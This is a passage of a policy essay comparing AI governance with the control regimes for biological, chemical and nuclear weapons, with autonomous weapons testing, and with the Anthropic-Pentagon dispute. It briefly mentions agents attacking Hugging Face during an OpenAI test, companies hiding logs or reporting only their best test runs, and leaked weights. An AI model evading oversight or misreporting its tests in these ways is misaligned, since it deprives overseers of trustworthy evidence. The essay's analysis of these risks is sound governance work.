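Testing a finished model has not fully solved the problem. Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the rewrite that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing these tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a long trial with people working in a real laboratory, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end.

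People can misjudge even a familiar germ. In 1950 the US Navy sprayed San Francisco with bacteria that it considered harmless, to see how an attack would spread. Doctors now know that the species can infect people who are already ill. If a new germ closely resembles a biosafety level 4 germ, American biologists treat it as level 4 until they have enough data to move it. Anthropic did something similar when it applied stricter safeguards to models that it could not confidently place below a threshold. However, resemblance is a weaker guide for AI, because developers build each new model to do things that its predecessors could not.

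Research that may make a virus more dangerous is a closer parallel, since nobody knows the result until someone has done the experiment. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some such work on influenza and two other viruses. It lifted the pause in 2017, after writing a procedure for reviewing each proposal based on what the experiment could reasonably be expected to produce. The equivalent for AI would be a review before training, based on a forecast of the model's abilities. Such forecasts will sometimes be wrong, but reviewers would see the plan while developers could still change it.

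Biosafety levels are also a precedent for only part of what an AI company does. A level 4 laboratory does not give the public access to its pathogens, so the rules for releasing a model have no real counterpart in biosafety, and Anthropic had to invent them.

Biosafety levels do not stop an authorised person from taking a pathogen out of the laboratory. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at Fort Detrick, who killed himself before he could be tried. A scientific panel later judged that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish who sent the spores.

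Anthropic's ASL-3 security has a similar gap for sophisticated insiders. The company argues that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly change the risk. This overlooks the possibility that one of those employees could post the weights online, which would give everyone an unguarded model.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

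The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, in 1972. The following year it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed them. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people. It stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some germs for use in long-range missiles. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped developing biological weapons.

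In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a military laboratory there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 they sent doctors to the United States to present their evidence. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to give up biological weapons, found their account plausible.

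After the Soviet Union collapsed, Matthew Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk to investigate the 1979 anthrax outbreak. They interviewed survivors and the families of the dead, and worked out where each patient had been during the day in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farm animals had died of anthrax in villages farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, shortly before people began to fall ill.

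Bad meat could not explain why cases followed the wind across 50 kilometres of countryside, although it could have explained a cluster of patients in one district, who might have bought from the same market stall. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had also kept tissue samples from the victims and hidden them from the KGB. The samples showed that the victims had breathed in the spores. Meselson and his colleagues published their findings in *Science* in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

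Meselson was an expert with no wish to protect the Soviet army, but he still reached the wrong conclusion while Soviet officials chose what evidence he saw. An AI company could mislead accident investigators in the same way by choosing which logs they see.

### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and has more than 180 members. It bans germs and toxins in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so whether a stock is legal depends on its owner's intent. The same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon. A small sample can also be grown into a large one, so inspectors have no fixed quantity to look for.

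The Biological Weapons Convention lacks inspections for political reasons as much as biological ones. The Soviet Union had long refused inspections on its territory. American officials doubted that anyone could verify the treaty, but they accepted it because the United States had already given up biological weapons and thought they had little military use. Since 1987 members have agreed to send one another yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but nobody checks the reports. The office that helps members with the paperwork had three staff when Wasil and colleagues described it.

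Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to add checks on compliance. Governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories, officials would have visited some of them at random, and members could have asked for an investigation if they suspected a violation. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001.

Wasil and colleagues give two reasons for the rejection. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that a cheat could still hide work in "legitimately undeclared facilities". The United States also worried that inspectors would learn its companies' trade secrets. More thorough inspections would have answered the first objection but strengthened the second.

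A calculation shows why random visits looked weak to Mahley. Suppose that a country has 10,000 sites able to hide a weapons project, that inspectors visit 100 a year, and that a visit to the right site exposes the project half the time. These figures are invented. The yearly chance of discovery is

100/10,000 × 0.5 = 0.005

If inspectors have a 0.5 per cent chance each year of visiting the site that matters, their chance of visiting it at least once in ten years is 1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. The chance is zero if they may visit only declared sites and the government has not declared that one.

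Mahley was right about the random visits, but the draft protocol also provided for investigations of suspicious outbreaks. After Sverdlovsk, such an investigation might have found in weeks what Meselson's team found years later. The Soviet Union could have obstructed the investigators, but refusing them would have looked much worse than blaming the outbreak on contaminated meat. The United States rejected this part of the protocol along with the rest and proposed no replacement treaty.

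Chemical weapons have a much stronger treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and its 193 members belong to an organisation whose inspectors routinely visit chemical plants and watch governments destroy old weapons. In 2023 the inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another at about 12 hours' notice. The accused country cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's executive council can stop the inspection.

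Chemical weapons are easier to inspect for than biological ones because an army needs tonnes of them, and factories make them from ingredients that governments can list and track. The Chemical Weapons Convention still has serious limits. In its first 25 years, no member demanded a challenge inspection. Syria joined in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons, even after inspectors had established that it was doing so. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's rights, but Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the UN Security Council.

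### Two comparisons across technologies

Wasil and colleagues studied five international arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the US-Russian treaties that reduced nuclear arsenals, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate arms export controls. They concluded that an agreement on AI would need strong verification, technical experts who could keep up with the field, a balance between openness and secrecy, and benefits that gave countries a reason to join. They warned that most of these institutions depend on others to punish violations.

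The main evidence offered on verification is that the Biological Weapons Convention lacked it and failed to expose Biopreparat, the secret Soviet programme. This is suggestive, but biological weapons are also harder to find, so the treaty might have failed even with inspectors. Iraq is a better test because UN inspectors had far greater powers there after the 1991 Gulf War than any treaty gives, yet Iraq denied until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors' breakthrough came from trade records showing that Iraq had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use. Inspection can therefore expose a biological weapons programme, but in Iraq it took four years, in a defeated country, with help from outside records.

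In Wasil's cases, insiders and opponents also often found violations before inspectors did. Two defectors revealed the scale of Biopreparat, and an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites. An AI agreement would probably depend on people like them, so protecting employees who report violations deserves as much attention as inspection. Anthropic has promised not to retaliate against staff who report breaches of its policy, but nobody outside the company can enforce that promise.

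For the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He found that rules last when the people involved agree on norms, that physical things are much easier to control than software, and that governments need the cooperation of private companies. He did not pick one model for AI. His recommendation depends on how the technology develops:

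- If dangerous AI needs great resources and physical equipment that officials can monitor, an institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency may suit it.
- If AI poses little risk, industry can largely govern itself, as the internet's engineers did.
- If AI is both dangerous and easy to make, governments should work with researchers on shared norms, as they did for genetic engineering.

Vermeer warns against copying American export controls on strong encryption. The controls slowed its spread, but determined users got it anyway, and the weakened products made for export left security holes that lasted for decades.

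Vermeer takes his example of good norms from the 1975 Asilomar conference. Scientists had voluntarily stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA because they feared creating harmful microbes. About 140 people met in California and agreed to resume the work under safety rules. Vermeer doubts that a pause would work for AI at present, because researchers do not agree on its risks. He notes that AI developers promptly ignored a call for one in 2023.

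Vermeer deliberately leaves biological weapons out of his account of genetic engineering, which makes Asilomar look more reassuring than it should. Five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus when Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, was about two years old. Asilomar's norms worked among researchers who wanted to avoid accidents but did not restrain a government that wanted weapons. If AI becomes both dangerous and easy to make, shared norms will help against carelessness but do almost nothing to stop a hostile state.

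### Whether AI resembles biology more than nuclear technology

The answer depends partly on what counts as a scarce input for AI. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point to computing power. They argue that training the most capable models requires huge numbers of advanced chips, which officials could trace, and they want governments to be able to halt the largest training runs. The table treats computing power as the scarce input for training and covers finished models separately where the difference matters.

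| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Some ingredients, many of them common in industry | Few materials, but considerable skill | Advanced chips for training, far fewer for running a finished model |
| Detectability | High for large plants and test explosions | Moderate, since military quantities need factories | Low, since weapons work can look like medical research | High for the largest data centres, low for a copied model |
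| Civilian use | Power and medicine, at relatively few sites | Very wide | Very wide, in medicine and farming | Very wide, in almost every industry |
| Ease of copying | Hard, since each bomb needs new material | Moderate, since each batch needs new ingredients | Fairly easy for a skilled person with a live sample | Almost free for anyone with the weights |

Training a frontier model has more in common with nuclear technology than with biology, since it needs a rare input and a large facility, and few organisations can afford it. Once trained, though, the model is more like a pathogen, because one stolen copy can supply any number of users and inspectors have little to look for.

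AI is also likely to become more like biology over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that better methods keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models the amount halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take, after four years or six halvings,

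10²⁵ × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ operations

A training run that now needs a large data centre could later fit in a much smaller one, which would be harder to find. Chip monitoring can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but any fixed limit on computing power will cover fewer of the training runs that could produce it each year.

Governments can use the delay to prepare, and biology is again the better guide. Doctors watch for outbreaks, vaccinate people and stock treatments rather than relying on finding every dangerous germ. The equivalents for AI include fixing vulnerable software before attackers have models that are good at hacking, and getting companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check what customers order. These measures work whether or not a model has been copied, and nobody has to find the copies.

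## Testing and approving weapons that act on their own

Unlike treaty inspectors, who have to judge a weapons programme from outside, a defence ministry can see everything in its own programme. But the people who built the weapon and the officers who asked for it usually want it to pass its tests. Since the 1980s, the United States has tried to keep those people from deciding whether it does. Weapons that choose their own targets are harder to test, because testers have to judge the machine's decisions as well as its parts.

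Developmental testing checks whether a weapon system meets its specification. A radar can pass and still be useless to a tired crew on a crowded battlefield, and only operational testing, with ordinary troops and people playing the enemy, is likely to reveal this.

### The test office and the Sergeant York gun

Until the early 1980s, each US armed service ran its own operational tests and reported the results to the same chain of command that had asked for the weapon. Congress's auditors complained repeatedly that the tests were unrealistic and that bad news did not reach lawmakers. In 1983, over the Pentagon's objections, Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The director reports to the secretary of defense and Congress and does not work for the officials who buy weapons.

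The director approves the plans for operational tests of major weapons. The Pentagon cannot begin full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Contractors' employees may take part in the tests only in jobs they would also do in war. But the director has no veto, so a defense secretary can still buy a weapon after a damning report.

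The Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun was an early test of the arrangement. The Army wanted a gun that could keep up with its tanks and shoot down Soviet helicopters. To save time, Ford Aerospace built it from existing parts, including an old tank chassis and a radar adapted from the F-16 fighter. The radar had trouble picking out helicopters that hovered close to the ground. The Army still committed to production in 1982, before soldiers had put the gun through full operational trials.

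Those trials took place in 1985. That August the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, cancelled the gun, on which the government had spent about $1.8 billion. He said it was not enough of an improvement on existing weapons to justify the remaining cost. Soviet helicopters had also acquired missiles that could hit the gun from beyond its range, so the trials were not the only reason for the decision. Still, the trials gave Weinberger evidence that he could not get from the Army's enthusiasm for the gun. They would have saved far more money if the Army had held them before ordering it.

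### The Patriot missile in 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that can identify, track and fire at targets with very little human help. Its designers automated it because a crew may have only seconds to stop a ballistic missile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed all three people on board.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and would have been heading for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

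A British board of inquiry reported the next year that several things had gone wrong together:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered such missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed.
- The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic.
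- The crew's training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms.

The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy Hornet, after the system mistook his aircraft for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the first US policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. Nobody had decided to shoot, unlike in the first case, where a person had accepted the system's mistake.

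In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. The board credited the system with success against all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. But it also found that Patriot identified friendly aircraft poorly, and that exercises had exposed this weakness long before the war. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that crews were trained to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more control.

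The panel saw that the designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, while the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 4,600 for every missile that Patriot engaged. Suppose that the computer had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate):

41,000 × 1/10,000 ≈ 4 false missiles, against 9 real ones

Almost a third of the computer's warnings would then have been false, even though it classified 99.99 per cent of the aircraft correctly. Operators who had seen the system perform well in exercises full of simulated missiles would have had good reason to trust it, and little to alert them that its warnings were now more likely to be false.

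Ordinary testing might easily have missed the problem. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500. At that rate, the chance of seeing even one in 1,000 realistic test flights is

1 − (1 − 1/20,500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5 per cent

The calculation assumes that every sortie was equally exposed to Patriot, which was not true, but it shows why testers cannot wait for an accident. As with warheads, they can learn more from near misses, which here are wrong classifications that had no consequences. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, reported that tests had revealed misclassified tracks before the war. Developers had not fully fixed the problem, and the crews' training had not covered it.

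### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense first wrote a policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has chosen. Choosing a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, counts as choosing a target, but choosing a general type of tank does not. A drone sent to destroy any tanks of a given type that it finds is therefore autonomous.

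The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to a common belief, nor does it require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, reported that this phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and for how long a weapon may search for targets, without approving each shot.

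Unless it is exempt, a weapon needs approval from three senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check that the design leaves room for human judgement, accounts for the risk to people who are not targets, and comes with a plan for realistic tests. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research in a second review. By then, tests must have shown how reliable the weapon is when an enemy tries to fool it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

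The weapon's owners must then monitor it for changes in its surroundings, its data and its use, and test any altered software to make sure that safety features still work. The directive also applies the Pentagon's general safety standard, MIL-STD-882, but sets no numerical limit on unintended attacks. It calls on officials to reduce them to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and states that this does not mean the weapon must never fire. Walske's criteria for warheads could be much stricter because almost nobody wants a warhead to detonate.

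Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision, which added a flowchart and a working group to advise the services, made a vague process usable without adding major new limits. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone has used it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review under the 2012 policy. When the organisation asked, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The services may have avoided building such weapons or classified them as exempt, or the reviews may have stayed secret.

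### The exemptions

Several kinds of autonomous weapon are exempt from the senior reviews, though they must still pass the directive's ordinary tests and legal checks. The most important are weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack while an operator supervises and can intervene. They may select only objects as targets, not people. The exemption is sensible, because an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to decide, and the Pentagon considers such systems familiar enough not to need its highest review. But the best-documented killings by an automated American weapon involved Patriot, which would probably fall into this category.

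The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed them. The exemption seems more important now than it did then. A military version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's test would select targets and act against them without an operator, but the directive's rules would not apply to it.

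The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. According to AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, Congress has required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees, though not the public, within 30 days of any waiver, and to state the reason, the weapon involved and the expected duration.

### Legal reviews of weapons that keep changing

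Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers ask, for example, whether the weapon can be aimed at a specific military target and whether it causes needless suffering. The treaty does not require states to publish their findings, and only a minority are known to have a regular review procedure. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s.

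A legal review of an artillery shell stays valid for decades because the shell does not change. A review of a weapon that uses machine learning may rely on trials of how often it confuses a lorry full of refugees with one full of soldiers. If engineers then retrain the weapon on new images, the old results no longer show how often it makes that mistake. The new version may be better overall but worse at recognising one kind of lorry.

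Repeating the whole review after every update would be safe but slow, and a fixed version might soon fail against an enemy who had learned its weaknesses. As a compromise, Directive 3000.09 requires new senior reviews of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. This is a good list of the changes that could make old evidence irrelevant, but the word "substantially" is a weak point. The service that owns the weapon normally makes the first judgement and decides whether to ask the working group for advice, and it has an incentive to call a change minor. Many small updates can also add up to a large change without any one of them triggering a review.

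The Pentagon is now shortening some reviews. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons that calls for legal reviews within 10 days of lawyers receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using a weapon. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and role unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to the official release reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

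Reusing a sound review makes sense when drones are already attacking soldiers. But someone has to look at an update to find out whether it creates a new risk. And if a maker updated its software every week, each new version would arrive before a 10-day review of the previous one was finished.

### Faster approval and fewer testers

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the operational test office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, replied that such a small office might be unable to oversee critical programmes. The office kept its legal duties. Directive 3000.09 also gives it work on autonomous weapons that depends on people who understand both machine learning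 and combat, such as writing standards for realistic tests and for data collection after fielding.

The Pentagon's small office for responsible AI has also shrunk. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), only three of its ten authorised posts were filled in February. The article describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress and surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, which is the most important safeguard for a weapon that can change. Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

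In January 2026 the department announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. President Trump's main order on military AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), followed on 5 June. It blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that kept advanced tools from troops while rivals went ahead with little regard for human oversight. It calls for rigorous testing and keeps commanders accountable for how they use AI. It also orders an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, so parts of the 2023 text may be out of date.

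A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned Hegseth against a hurried revision that compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. His first published question was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous systems. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissed the order's promises about civil liberties as lip service. By contrast, Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read the June orders as a step towards caution from an administration that had at first left AI companies largely alone. The order's text partly supports both readings, because it requires both speed and testing and does not specify which takes priority when they conflict.

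The military's unpublished targeting manual, revised in April, suggests that speed may lead from current systems in which a person initiates each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Bloomberg reporters saw the manual, and NDTV carried their account in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon answered that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own, but that answer covers only present systems. Patriot crews were doing roughly the same job of human monitoring in 2003. A monitor needs time, independent information and practice at disagreeing with the machine, and the crew that shot down the Tornado was short of all three.

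On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, to begin by October 2027. A project called Agincourt is preparing for it in the meantime. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a single task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. If the same people test and deploy weapons, the project will weaken the separation Congress created in 1983, although the test office still has authority over major programmes.

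The project's leaders say that competitions, exercises and combat will determine which systems survive, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports. Combat is a realistic test of whether a drone hits tanks, and Ukraine has improved its drones quickly by learning from it. But it is a bad way to find out whether a drone occasionally attacks the wrong people, because people die before anyone discovers the fault, and the unit involved may never learn of the mistake.

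### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025, under usage rules written for government customers, and signed a contract worth up to $200 million that July. In September 2025 it demanded access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except two, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. These details come from a court petition Anthropic filed in its dispute with the Pentagon, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

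Negotiations failed early in 2026. In March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, barring defence contractors from using its products in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the results conflict.

In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. She found no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions. It held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why, and that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic would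 alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the department may keep removing Claude from its systems, though other parts of the government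 can still use it.

The dispute is both technical and political. The technical problem is whether a commander can rely on a model that its supplier might change. Testers have the same worry, since their results apply only to the version they tested. NSPM-11 addresses this by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Such a rule would make testing more reliable if it were applied to a fixed version on the government's own computers. Operational trials could also show in advance which orders the model would refuse.

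Testing cannot settle who should decide what the model is used for. The government argues that elected leaders and their officers, who answer for the use of force, should set its limits within the law, and that a company should not be able to overrule them. The argument for letting suppliers impose restrictions is that little law covers military AI and the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own directive, so a contract may be the only limit that outlasts a change of policy. NSPM-11 leaves little room for such limits. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, reads it as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products.

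### Who tests an AI model

AI companies do a great deal of developmental testing. They measure what a model can do, train it to refuse dangerous requests and hire people to attack it. They do much less operational testing before release, and often learn how ordinary users behave only after millions of them have the model. The larger difference from weapons testing is who has authority.

| | Major US weapon | Frontier AI model in the United States |
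|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The service proposes them, and the test office must approve the operational ones | Mostly the developer |
| Who can stop release | The defense secretary, or Congress by withholding money | Usually only the developer |
| Whether outsiders see the results | Congress gets the test office's reports, and the public gets an annual summary without the secret parts | The developer mostly decides what to publish |
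| What happens after a change | Further testing, and new senior reviews for some autonomous weapons | Mostly the developer's own policy |

AI companies are sometimes more open about testing than weapons programmes are. They often publish long accounts of their tests on release day, while the Pentagon does not confirm which autonomous weapons its senior officials have reviewed. But an AI company can leave out an embarrassing result without readers knowing.

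MeriTalk reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Submission is voluntary. The order lets government testers examine finished models early, but it doesn't give them the Pentagon test office's power to require a particular trial.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further by embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators inside a company could watch training and internal use, where some of the worst accidents have happened, instead of receiving a finished model a few weeks before launch. They could also notice if the company ran a test five times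 and reported only the best result.

Working inside a company would not by itself let evaluators choose the tests, publish the results or stop a release, and a company that invited them could also remove them. The Pentagon's test office has a legal mandate and a Senate-confirmed director, yet a single memo cut its staff by half. But the law still requires the Pentagon to wait for the office's report before beginning full production of a major weapon. Embedded evaluators would need similar protections, such as a fixed term, funding the company cannot withdraw, and the right to report to a regulator without the company's permission.

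They would also need a rule for when to retest. Companies update models already in use, connect them to new tools and offer them to new kinds of customers, often without renaming them. A developer could adapt Directive 3000.09's list by committing to new outside tests whenever a model's training, tasks, tools, users or likely attackers changed substantially, and letting the evaluators decide what counts as substantial.

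## Who controlled the atom after 1945, and proposals to control AI

The Pentagon's test office has some independence because Congress wrote it into law. In 1946 Congress used the same power far more drastically when it transferred the whole atomic bomb programme from the Army to civilians.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run the atomic programme under a part-time commission. Scientists from the Manhattan Project lobbied against it, and Senator Brien McMahon wrote a rival bill that put full-time civilians in charge. President Truman signed McMahon's bill, the Atomic Energy Act, in August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over on 1 January 1947.

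The Act gave five civilian commissioners extraordinary powers. The Commission owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and almost every plant that could make more. It could demand records, inspect other people's atomic work and control Restricted Data. Anyone who broke the main rules to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

Civilian control did not make decisions about atomic weapons more cautious. Nine senators and nine representatives oversaw the Commission through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Because the subject was secret, few other legislators knew enough to question either body, and the committee became enthusiastic about the weapons it oversaw. In 1949 three of the five commissioners opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. McMahon, who chaired the committee, pressed Truman to go ahead, and Truman did so in January 1950.

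Civilians also gradually lost custody of the bombs. In 1948 the defense secretary asked for custody of the stockpile and Truman refused. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman sent the Air Force nine nuclear cores. Eisenhower transferred many more weapons to the armed forces, which held most of the stockpile by 1959. President Johnson handed over the remaining finished weapons in 1967.

Civilians lost custody of nuclear weapons partly because commanders wanted the weapons close at hand, and partly because engineers adopted sealed-pit designs for unrelated reasons. Civilian custody had depended on civilians keeping the core while the Air Force held the rest of the weapon. The core of a sealed-pit weapon could not be stored separately, so whoever stored the weapon had a complete bomb.

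### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published a plan for international control. David Lilienthal, who later became the Commission's first chairman, led its panel of experts, and Oppenheimer supplied most of the technical ideas.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspectors could not police atomic plants owned by national governments. A reactor makes plutonium whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so inspectors would have to judge the owner's intentions. The report therefore proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any government that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would only have to detect the mine. The later treaty on biological weapons has no similarly clear test for a violation,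 which is one reason it has no inspectors.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and set up controls afterwards. In December ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

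Each side's proposal required the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have let foreign inspectors survey the Soviet Union while the Americans still had the only bombs, and Gromyko's would have made the Americans disarm before anyone could check the Soviets. Baruch's attack on the veto gave Stalin an easy reason to refuse, but Stalin was already building a bomb with the help of stolen designs and would probably have refused a milder plan too.

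### What the IAEA can do

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is far weaker than the authority Acheson's committee wanted. It owns no mines and runs no power stations. Its inspectors check that the parties to an agreement are keeping it, which is called verification. Most of their work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and has about 190 members.

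The treaty is a bargain between unequal parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to get them and accept inspections of their civil nuclear work. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons, but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Inspectors check the first promise by accounting for material, much as an auditor checks cash:

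missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

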